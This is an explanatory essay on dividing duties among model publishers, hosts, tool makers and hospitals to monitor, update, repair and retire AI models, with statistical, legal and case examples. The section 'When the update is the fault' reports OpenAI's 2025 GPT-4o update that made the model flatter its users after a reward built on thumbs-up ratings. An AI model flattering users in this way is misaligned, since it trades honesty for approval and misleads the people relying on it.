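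Open-weight release involves another party, the platform that distributes the files. Hugging Face (2026), one such platform, reported growing to 13 million users in 2025. It can put a warning on a model's page, remove the files, or use tags to trace which models were derived from others. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that the Act "barely contemplates" such platforms, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. It proposes that every company in the chain share whatever the others need to resolve an incident. The paper had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, which both host models and might acquire duties under this proposal.

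Platform warnings have a poor record so far. Hugging Face displays the results of outside security scans, yet Nguyen and colleagues found that 22% of the 16,977 models they studied, all flagged by such a scanner, still appeared in public code. The code patterns they examined showed no sign that developers had checked where a model came from. Some of these references are harmless, since the most common is to a tiny model used only for testing software. Still, a program can download a model automatically without anyone seeing the warning on its page. The platform could block the download, but that might disable a hospital's system without notice.

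No platform can judge the quality of nearly 3 million models. A narrower duty would be to forward a publisher's warning to the makers of derived models, keep the warning attached to the faulty version, and respond to serious reports. EU law doesn't require this. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept notices about illegal content, but a triage model isn't illegal content merely because it works badly. The Act also rules out a general obligation for hosting services to monitor what they store.

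This view is least useful when an organisation downloads a model and runs it alone. A hospital that does this has no B or D to call on. It can fairly be held responsible for upkeep because it chose to do without them, but it may not have realised how much work they do.

### Exemptions and their limits in EU law

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's prohibitions or certain transparency rules. If sorting referrals is a high-risk use, B would owe a provider's duties even if it gave the tool away.

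Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain a separate exemption for publishers of general-purpose models who share the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence. These publishers need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for firms like B, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, an open-weight model also fails to qualify if its licence prohibits commercial use.

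This exemption has a limited effect on maintenance. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duties after release comparable to those for riskier models, whether or not the weights are public. But B loses documentation that would have described the model's capabilities and limits.

#### Written agreements with publishers

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with suppliers, but exempts those that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's text limits this exemption to components "other than general-purpose AI models". B therefore needs an agreement with A to use A's free model, but would not need one with the developer of a free program that turns scanned letters into text.

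Lawmakers had some reason to distinguish the two, because B's tool depends heavily on the model. But B can download the model without telling anyone, and a popular publisher could hardly negotiate with thousands of firms. A might publish standard terms that B accepts by downloading, including a promise to announce serious faults, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the Act. A might instead forbid high-risk uses, but a licence that restricts use may no longer count as free and open-source, and A could then lose its other exemptions. The companies have until at least December 2027 to resolve this.

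#### Recital 12 and the release strategy

The EU has a new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under recital 12 of the regulation, a provider's duties when people get around its safeguards depend partly on its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

The recital also suggests that a provider with effective control, for instance through a website, could track and report misuse. A company that runs an image service might therefore have to block a trick its users discovered. A company that published the model's weights might have to issue a corrected version and notify the platforms distributing the old one, although the recital doesn't list these steps.

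Regulators would have a fair answer to a publisher who argued that no correction is reasonable because the kind of release it chose makes correction nearly impossible. The safeguards must already allow for foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical change. But the rule covers only two kinds of material, and a recital only helps courts interpret the binding articles. The rule would not oblige A to correct a model that overlooked symptoms in referral letters.

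#### Stewards of open-source software

Williams and colleagues note that the EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity standards for manufacturers of digital products, including AI systems. Manufacturers must normally handle security weaknesses for at least five years. The Act also has an intermediate category that might suit some publishers of open-weight models.

An "open-source software steward" owes much less. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular free and open-source software intended for commercial use. Non-profit software foundations are the typical example. A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that the steward is involved in developing the software. Authorities cannot fine it for breaches.

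As adopted, the law set start dates of 11 September 2026 for manufacturers' reporting duties and 11 December 2027 for most other provisions, including the article on stewards. According to its preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market.

A would probably not qualify as a steward. It might well count as a manufacturer if it published the model to attract customers to a paid service, and a model released without its source code might not be open-source software under the law. The law also concerns weaknesses that attackers can exploit, so it could cover a model file that let strangers take over C's computers, but not a tendency to under-rate older patients. Still, a similar category for model publishers might be a good compromise, because it would require them to handle reports of faults properly without making them guarantee every copy.

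The new Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a medical tool it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software. A patient harmed by a defect could still claim from the company, but the company might be unable to recover the money from anyone else.

### What a publisher can do about a serious fault

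Suppose A learns, two years after publishing its model, that the model tends to ignore the last page of long documents. Five copies are in use:

- D serves A's original model to its customers.
- B has fine-tuned the model into the triage tool.
- A clinic runs the original on a server with no internet connection.
- Another clinic uses a quantised copy that a volunteer uploaded under a new name.
- An insurer uses a model that somebody made by merging several others, without recording that A's was one of them.

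A would probably first issue an advisory naming the affected versions, describing the fault and suggesting a stopgap, such as splitting long letters in two. D and B would probably see it, since they work with A's model every day. The two clinics might not, and the insurer would have no reason to think it was affected.

Many organisations know little about where their models came from. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Undocumented base models were an obstacle for 40% of publishers and 45.3% of users. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied, and those who did may care more than most about such matters.

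When respondents suspected a flaw in a base model, they relied more on testing their own models than on tracing whether those models derived from it. A could therefore include a short test in its advisory, perhaps ten long letters with the crucial symptom on the last page. If the insurer came across the test, it could discover the fault without knowing that its model was partly A's.

A could then issue corrected weights if it still had the staff and the training data. If it published them under the old name, programs that always fetch the latest version would receive them automatically. The people running those programs might not notice, so A would itself have made a silent update. If it used a new name, only people who chose to switch would get the correction.

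Whichever name is used, the new weights would not reach the clinic, which has no internet connection. The quantised copy would stay faulty until the volunteer made a new one, and the merged model would stay faulty too. B would have to fine-tune and test its tool again. *ReLoRA* proposes that developers publish compatibility data with each update, so that firms like B could cheaply adapt their changes to it.

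Notifying hosts and repositories would help people who had never read the advisory. D could replace the original model for all its customers in a day. Hugging Face could post warnings on A's page and on the pages of derived models, including the volunteer's if the volunteer had recorded the parent. The warnings would not reach users of B's tool, which has no public page, or of the merged model, which has no tag linking it to A. Removing the old files from A's page would prevent new downloads there, but people could still get them from other sites, and researchers would find it harder to study the fault.

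A could have prepared for this when it first published the model. Hugging Face lets publishers require people to log in and share contact details before downloading. If A had required this, it would have had contact details for the clinic with no internet connection, though not for the one that got its copy from the volunteer.

Finally, A could mark the old version as unsupported to tell buyers and auditors that nobody is repairing it. Existing copies would still work, and the label may not lead many people to switch. Of 328 model changes that developers had explained, Banyongrakkul and colleagues attributed only 12 to the retirement of a model or a function.

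The label would be more useful if A had already announced the date when it first published the model, because the clinics could then have planned a replacement before they started using the model. The insurer would still miss the label, since nobody there knows to look for A's model, and would have to discover the fault by checking its own results.

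## Who is able to detect a failure after release

The insurer's chance of finding the fault that way depends on how large the fault is and how many results it checks. Hospital C has the same problem, and much of the dispute over duties depends on whether C can detect a decline by itself. If it can't, the decline will go unnoticed under a law that leaves monitoring to deployers. A decline that only C can see will also go unnoticed if the law leaves monitoring to developers.

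### How many letters C must check

Suppose firm B's triage tool makes a serious mistake, such as grading an urgent letter as routine, in 2% of letters, and the rate then rises to 3%. The number of patients who wait too long rises by half. If C checks 200 letters a month, it will typically find four mistakes before the rise and six afterwards, but chance alone often produces a difference of two.

To tell a real rise from luck, C has to decide how often it can tolerate being wrong. A common choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of catching a rise of the expected size (the power). C then needs roughly this many checked letters from before the rise, and as many again from after it:

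n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much the counts vary by chance. The last bracket is the size of the rise, and because the formula squares it, detecting a rise half as large takes nearly four times as many letters.

At 200 letters a month, C would need about 19 months for each period. Fifty hospitals that each checked 200 letters a month and pooled their results would need about 12 days.

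Pooling works here because all 50 hospitals have the same fault. If the rate rises only at C, perhaps because local doctors have adopted a new letter template, the other 49 hospitals stay at 2% and the pooled rate rises only to 2.02%. The table shows what each of the two periods would require.

| Rise in serious mistakes | C alone | 50 hospitals, looking only at the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% at every hospital | 370 letters, under 2 months | 370 letters, about 1 day |
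| 2% to 3% at every hospital | 3,800 letters, 19 months | 3,800 letters, 12 days |
| 2% to 3% at C only | 3,800 letters, 19 months | 7.7 million letters, 64 years |

C can therefore catch a large failure fairly quickly without help. B, or anyone else who receives results from many hospitals, is much better placed to catch a small fault in the tool itself. Nobody is well placed to catch a small fault that exists only at C.

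The pool could keep each hospital's results separate and compare C's recent results with its earlier ones. But 50 such comparisons would produce two or three false alarms in every round. Cutting the chance of any false alarm in a round to about 5% would raise the number of letters needed per period to about 8,300, or almost three and a half years of C's checks.

Agent-based monitoring is one attempt to combine the benefits of both approaches. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) describes pooling everything centrally as the usual practice, and proposes giving each hospital its own monitoring program and having a central system combine the warnings. The test was a simulation using real breast cancer images, so it does not show how well hospitals would run such a scheme.

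Separating the results by age also makes it easier to detect a failure that affects one age group, but somebody has to think of doing it. If mistakes about patients over 80 double from 10% to 20%, as in the inspector's example, C needs only about 200 letters about these patients per period to detect the change. At 30 a month, C takes six or seven months to collect them, while the pool takes about four days.

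### Faster and cheaper checks

C can weigh evidence of a failure as it arrives, without waiting for a fixed period to end. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends methods for doing this. Researchers have applied one of them in retrospect to deaths at a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them.

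A related method, the cumulative-sum chart, would suit C. It keeps a running total that never falls below zero. Each serious mistake might add 40 points, and each acceptable grade might subtract one. At a 2% mistake rate, 200 letters contain about four mistakes and lower the total by 36 points. At 3%, they contain about six and raise it by 46. C chooses a level in advance and investigates when the total passes it. A lower level gives earlier warnings but more false ones.

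Checking takes a lot of specialists' time. If each letter takes ten minutes, 3,800 letters take more than 600 hours. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work. It tests language models in place of radiologists to check the results of a commercial tool that looks for bleeding in the brain.

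Automatic checkers could make large samples affordable, but they can also fail. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of an AI judge that scores clinical notes written by another AI. The judge's scores might hold steady as more notes omit the follow-up instructions, and only a clinician's audit would reveal the omissions. So C would still need specialists to check a sample of the checkers' work.

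C can also monitor the model's inputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, did this for a model that selects chronically ill patients for nurse follow-up. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of a blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. Such a warning can be ambiguous. The paper notes that the shift could have affected the final risk score if the model had given the test more weight, which suggests that it made little difference.

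The multi-agent paper cites research indicating that more than 90% of AI models can lose performance over time, though this figure doesn't establish how much they lose or how soon. The causes matter more for dividing the duties, and the paper most often attributes the loss to subtle changes in the input data, such as a new scanning protocol or a replaced device. A hospital knows when it has bought a scanner, but a developer may not, so it makes sense for the deployer to watch its inputs and tell the supplier about changes.

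### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can also use a poor model for years without noticing. In 2018 Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record systems, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The review explains that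 staff had not recognised this because they see alerts one patient at a time.

Epic and the hospitals could both have reported their figures honestly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined tests covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, but results varied enormously between tests, and chance could explain very little of that variation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for earlier outside tests. The low end is slightly worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5.

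Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version outperformed the old one at all four. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's alert threshold could miss many patients or get far too many alerts.

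This history poses a problem for both the developer view and the deployer view. Epic had a channel to hundreds of hospitals, and the hospitals had the patients, yet independent research was needed to expose the problem publicly. Epic could then improve the model for every hospital, but each hospital still had to test the new version on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

Even a careful local test can misjudge a model whose output affects patients' care, and this error is hard to remove. Wong and colleagues point out that alerts may change the timing of doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures. Their study used those orders to identify sepsis, so the model could look more accurate than it was. C would have a similar problem if it compared grades with outcomes. A patient graded as urgent sees a specialist sooner and may recover as a result, which makes a correct grade look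 like a false alarm.

### How many hospitals check

Surveys suggest that more hospitals now test their models. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias. The data came from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to MedTech Dive.

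A later government report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), found more encouraging results using the same survey and its 2024 successor. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after putting it into use. Only 58% did this post-release evaluation or monitoring for all or most of their models.

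The rise since Nong's study is smaller than it appears from these headline figures. Chang and colleagues report that in 2023, 63% of hospitals checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% did so for bias, which is close to Nong's results. Nong and colleagues probably counted only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. In 2024, these shares rose to 71% and 57%, which is still a real improvement.

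These results are also self-reported. About half of the invited hospitals responded in 2024, and 18% of respondents with predictive AI did not know whether their hospital checked it after introducing it. The published results do not give the number of cases each hospital reviewed. A hospital that reviewed 50 cases once a year could truthfully say it checked its AI, but by the calculation above it would have almost no chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 3%.

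The results also don't cover tools like B's very well, because the evaluation questions were about predictive AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Their study measured adoption, so it's unclear whether hospitals' checking of these tools kept up.

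Requiring every deployer to monitor its models would be hardest on the hospitals that now do the least monitoring. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local tests. Suppliers could help many of them. Richwine and colleagues report that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their electronic records. Such a company is already connected to many hospitals and could collect their results, as B could for its triage tool.

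### Whether outsiders can tell which model they are using

Developers publish safety tests, which would be more useful to C if it could confirm that the tests apply to the model on D's servers. Abraham and Bucknall, whose study of silent updates supplied the DeepSeek example, investigated whether outsiders can confirm this.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers out of 37 points, using 29 questions on topics such as version names, change records and safety tests. They scored seven hosts separately on four questions. They relied on public documents and ordinary API access, and used archived pages to see what companies had disclosed up to a year earlier.

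The developers averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though limited access to Meta's service prevented some checks. Six hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. These scores measure public disclosure, so a company could score badly while doing careful work in private.

None of the nine developers lets an outsider match the model behind its API to a particular safety evaluation, although seven publish numerical safety results. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version OpenAI tested.

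Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed version that it evaluated. Customers still have to trust that Anthropic's servers run that version with the same instructions and filters. Replicate, one of the hosts, has solved part of this problem by labelling each version with a code computed from its contents. A customer who records the code can later check whether the version has changed.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. This matters more for the averages than for the finding that no developer provides the link, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for a counterexample on every question where all the companies scored zero.

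They also found that six of the nine developers have terms that may restrict benchmarking, meaning systematic tests of a model's performance. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing uses, which could plausibly cover it. C would probably be safe testing a tool it uses for its own patients. A firm that wanted to sell monitoring to 300 hospitals, or a researcher who wanted to publish a comparison, would have more reason to worry. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

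It would be unfair to make C responsible for knowing which model it is using when no developer gives it a way to check. A and D should have to identify each version and announce changes, while C can reasonably be expected to test the tool it receives. Researchers have developed ways to detect a changed model from its answers alone, which could help, but a change does not necessarily make a model worse.

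### Four systems and one patient

Sometimes every supplier's product passes its own checks and the patient still comes to harm. The ward alarm that might work less well after another vendor's update belongs to a longer chain in Schnurr's invented hospital, which uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- A risk scorer estimates the danger of death or serious complications before surgery.
- An anaesthesia adviser suggests doses and is more cautious with patients whose risk score is high.
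- A ward alarm watches for deterioration after surgery. It reacts sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, to spare staff needless alarms.
- A bed planner uses the alarm system's estimates to help decide who can leave intensive care or go home.

Suppose the updated risk scorer correctly rates an 82-year-old patient as medium-risk, where the old version would have rated her high-risk. The anaesthesia adviser then gives less cautious advice about her care. The ward alarm, still set for the old scores, takes longer to alert a nurse. The bed planner receives no sign of trouble and suggests sending her home, where she deteriorates.

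The first vendor's monitoring shows an improvement, and the other three vendors have changed nothing. The maker of the ward alarm might notice that fewer patients now arrive with high scores, if it receives that information at all, but it could easily conclude that the hospital is treating healthier people.

Only the hospital has the patient's whole record, so it has to monitor the outcome of the entire pathway. Pooling data with other hospitals may not help, because this hospital may be the only one that has connected these four systems. The hospital also needs to know the date of the update, or it will have no obvious point at which to divide its outcome data into before and after. This is a good reason to require suppliers to announce every update, even one that improves their own product.

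The case is invented, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. But it weakens the argument that a supplier with thousands of customers will always see more than any one of them. Schnurr also notes that the provider of a general-purpose system may know little about how even a few customers use it.

### What hospitals can share without sharing records

The 12-day calculation assumes that 50 hospitals pool their results. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) envisages developers tracking drift while the organisations that adopt a professional tool check its safety in clinical work. It warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations and the privacy problems will take many parties to resolve.

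Hospitals can pool their results without exchanging patient records. In the sepsis study, each of the four health systems ran the same analysis on its own data, and the researchers combined only the results. Each month, C could send B the number of letters it checked and the number of serious mistakes, with separate figures for patients over 80. That would be enough for the calculation, provided every hospital defined a serious mistake the same way.

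Even a count of mistakes can reveal who a patient is. If a village clinic reports one mistake about one patient over 95, the neighbours may know who that was. The clinic could combine several months of counts before reporting, but this delays the warning.

Counts are also much better for detecting a fault than for explaining it. Someone has to read the letters to discover that the missed patients all had their worst symptoms on the last page. C could remove the names, but a rare disease and a home town may still identify a patient. It might be safer for B to send C a diagnostic test that C can run on its own computers. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* also suggests running open models locally to avoid exposing health information to outside companies.

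Suppliers have secrets too, and A might refuse to give B details of a weakness that attackers could exploit. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could examine the details in confidence, or that A could give them to the authorities. The companies could arrange for a third party by contract, but disclosure to the authorities would need official guidance, because Article 25(4) does not let suppliers discharge their duty to the provider by informing a regulator. Schnurr also sees a case for a shared incident database like those in aviation and cybersecurity.

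Privacy is a strong reason to keep C's referral letters from A, and A could learn about most faults in its model from B's findings instead. Privacy does little to justify C withholding monthly counts from B, or B never asking for them.

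## Who can repair a model without causing new harm

Suppose hospital C sends its monthly counts to firm B, and the two establish that the triage tool under-rates patients over 80. Someone now has to make a change, but one that helps those patients may harm others. A duty to repair is therefore much more useful if the company that owes it can also check what else the repair has done.

### Six repairs

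| Repair | Who can usually make it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A for the original model, B for the triage tool | Grades that were right become wrong |
| New instructions | B, and C if the tool lets customers add their own | The tool overreacts to the new wording |
| An added filter or check | A, B or D | It stops or flags the wrong letters |
| Restricted use | C | Staff have more letters to read |
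| Return to an earlier version | D, if it kept a copy | Old faults come back |
| Withdrawal | C at one hospital, B or D everywhere | Nobody is left who can sort letters by hand |

Restricting use is often the best first step. For example, nurses could grade every letter about a patient over 80 and leave the others to the tool. Retraining may be a more lasting fix, but B first has to know why the tool fails. If local doctors have adopted a new letter template, more training on old letters won't help. If host D has lowered the model's numerical precision, B should ask D to restore the old setting instead of changing the model's parameters.

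### When the update is the fault

OpenAI used several of these repairs within a few days when it reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which had made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out the update over a Thursday and Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly removed much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

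OpenAI controlled the model, the servers and the chatbot, but still took about four days after the release ended to remove the faulty version. In the hospital case, three companies might have to agree before anyone restored anything.

The update had also been through OpenAI's normal checks. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Results from its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

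B could easily make the same mistake. Staff at a crowded clinic might prefer a triage tool that marks fewer letters as urgent, so their approval would be poor evidence that an update was safe.

An update can also improve a model overall and still break a particular use of it. Abraham and Bucknall cite a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would have failed. More recently, *Heirloom* found that updated AI models for phones can get questions wrong that earlier versions got right, even when overall accuracy barely changes.

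B should therefore compare versions letter by letter. Suppose the old version grades 180 of C's 200 test letters correctly and the new one grades 184. The new version may have corrected 12 old mistakes and made eight new ones. If all eight are urgent letters that it now grades as routine, C should refuse the update. The higher total could also be due to chance, since the versions differ on 20 letters and a fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least as uneven as 12 to eight about half the time.

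### Keeping a tested version and correcting it

C can protect itself from bad updates by version pinning, which means fixing an application to one unchanging version of a model, but this can be difficult. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers in their study offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can pin. Only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. The host Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Even when the model is pinned, the host can change the filters and instructions around it.

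Pinning's more serious drawback is that it also blocks improvements. If A fixes its model's tendency to miss the ends of long documents, a triage tool pinned to the old version will keep missing them. An unpinned tool may get the fix the same night, along with anything else A has changed.

Whether it is riskier to wait or to install an untested update depends on the fault. Suppose B needs a month to test an update, and the old fault harms ten patients a month. Suppose one update in 20 introduces a new fault, which B's test would catch but which would otherwise harm 100 patients before anyone noticed. Installing the update untested harms five patients on average, while waiting harms ten, so B should install it at once. If the old fault harms only one patient a month, B should test first.

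B can make this choice well only if A reveals how serious the old fault is. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine developers keep public release notes, but only two explicitly flag changes that matter for safety. The notes cover launches and prices much more consistently than changes in how existing models behave. Customers who rely on them may be unable to tell an urgent fix from a change in the model's tone.

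The EU's Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this for ordinary software by requiring manufacturers, where technically feasible, to supply security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. A could do something similar with a new instruction or filter. Retraining is less suited to this because one round can change the model's answers to letters unrelated to the fault.

### Changes approved in advance

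The FDA lets manufacturers make some significant changes to AI devices without a new marketing submission each time, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer first writes a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the device.

Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's current advice on writing them, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their effects.

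If B's tool were a regulated device, its plan might allow retraining twice a year on recent letters. Before each release, B would test the new version on letters it had kept out of training, including 300 about patients over 80. The plan would specify a pass mark for the whole test set and another for each age group. Under the plan, B could release a version to hospitals without further FDA review only if it passed. If B wanted the tool to grade psychiatric referrals as well, it would normally need a new submission, because nobody had reviewed that change.

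Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the FDA can clear such a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any such change". If B's tool fails older patients, B therefore couldn't win approval by promising to fix it later. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the FDA can also require performance checks and notices to users if the device does not work as intended.

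The U.S. Code also limits rival manufacturers that use the 510(k) route to comparing their device with a competitor's product as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each company could match the latest altered version of another's product, and the devices would move steadily away from anything the FDA has examined.

Such plans work well for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. C worries most about faults that nobody foresaw, and repairing them may require a change outside the plan. B would then have to wait for a review while the tool kept making mistakes, unless C restricted its use. B could reduce this problem by including emergency measures in the plan, such as returning to the last accepted version.

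A plan also covers one product at a time, so it could miss the kind of harm in Schnurr's hypothetical hospital, where one vendor's planned update may have disrupted another vendor's ward alarm. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes could also miss such harm.

A cannot easily use such a plan for its general-purpose model. Schnurr points out that these systems generally have no initial assessment for a defined purpose, so there is no baseline for comparing changes. B has a defined purpose and could have a baseline. It could pin A's model, list a switch to A's next version as a planned change, and test that version on referral letters before using it.

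Schnurr notes that, for changes outside the exemption, EU product guidance allows a manufacturer to skip tests of anything the modification did not affect. That is sensible for a machine with a new guard rail, but with a retrained model, B may have to run most of the tests to find out what the change affected.

### How long support should last

Any duty to repair needs an end date. Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to handle security weaknesses for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must also tell buyers the month and year when support ends. The Act concerns cybersecurity and excludes products under the EU's medical device rules, so it is more useful as a model for B's tool than as a rule that would bind B.

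Developers often retire AI models much sooner than five years. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024 and retired it from its own service after about 25 months, though Amazon kept listing it for almost five more months. The gap was longer for Cohere's Command R. Abraham and Bucknall report that Cohere withdrew the March 2024 version from its own service on 15 September 2025, while Amazon served it until 19 August 2026, 338 days later.

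Amazon kept serving Claude 3 Haiku after Anthropic retired it, which gave Amazon's customers time to test a replacement. If someone had discovered a serious flaw in the model in July 2026, after the retirement, Amazon could have added a filter or stopped serving it, but Anthropic had the training records. Whether Anthropic had to help Amazon's customers would have depended on contracts. A host that keeps serving a retired version should at least state who, if anyone, will repair it.

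Notice periods also matter because they limit how much checking can be done before a model is retired. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 promised customers at least 60 days' notice. A programmer can change the model name in an afternoon, but C, who checks 200 letters a month, could examine only about 400 in 60 days. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to detect a tripling of serious mistakes but far too few to detect a 50% increase.

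The Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers stop fixing older software versions if users can move to the latest one free of charge, without paying to adjust their hardware and software. This is reasonable for a word processor, but for C the latest version is a different triage tool, and the main burden of moving is the time specialists need to test it. An equivalent rule for AI would have to account for that time too, or a supplier could end support for a tested tool merely by offering an untested one.

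Making A serve every old model for five years would be expensive, because each one needs servers even when few customers use it. A more practical rule would put the commitment in the contract the customer plans around. If B sells C a five-year contract, B should either secure the underlying model for five years or promise to move C to a new one and pay for the tests. Keeping a copy of a model is much cheaper than serving it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which allows it to bring a model back but doesn't oblige it to.

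### Waymo's recalls

Many of these difficulties arise because different companies make, host and use a model. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, faces almost none of these problems. It develops its driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, so it doesn't have to persuade a customer to install an update.

In November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal,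 2026) reports that Waymo finished the software update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

The other recall still had no fix on 30 November, when Rivers reported that Waymo was working on one. Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, though the company reported no collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

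Waymo had already tried to repair similar faults twice that year. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software, which every vehicle capable of driverless operation had received by 29 June. The closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall began about three months later.

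These incidents may have had different causes. The April cars missed signs, while Waymo traced the May cases partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Still, the June repair reached every car it was meant for but evidently did not make closed lanes safe.

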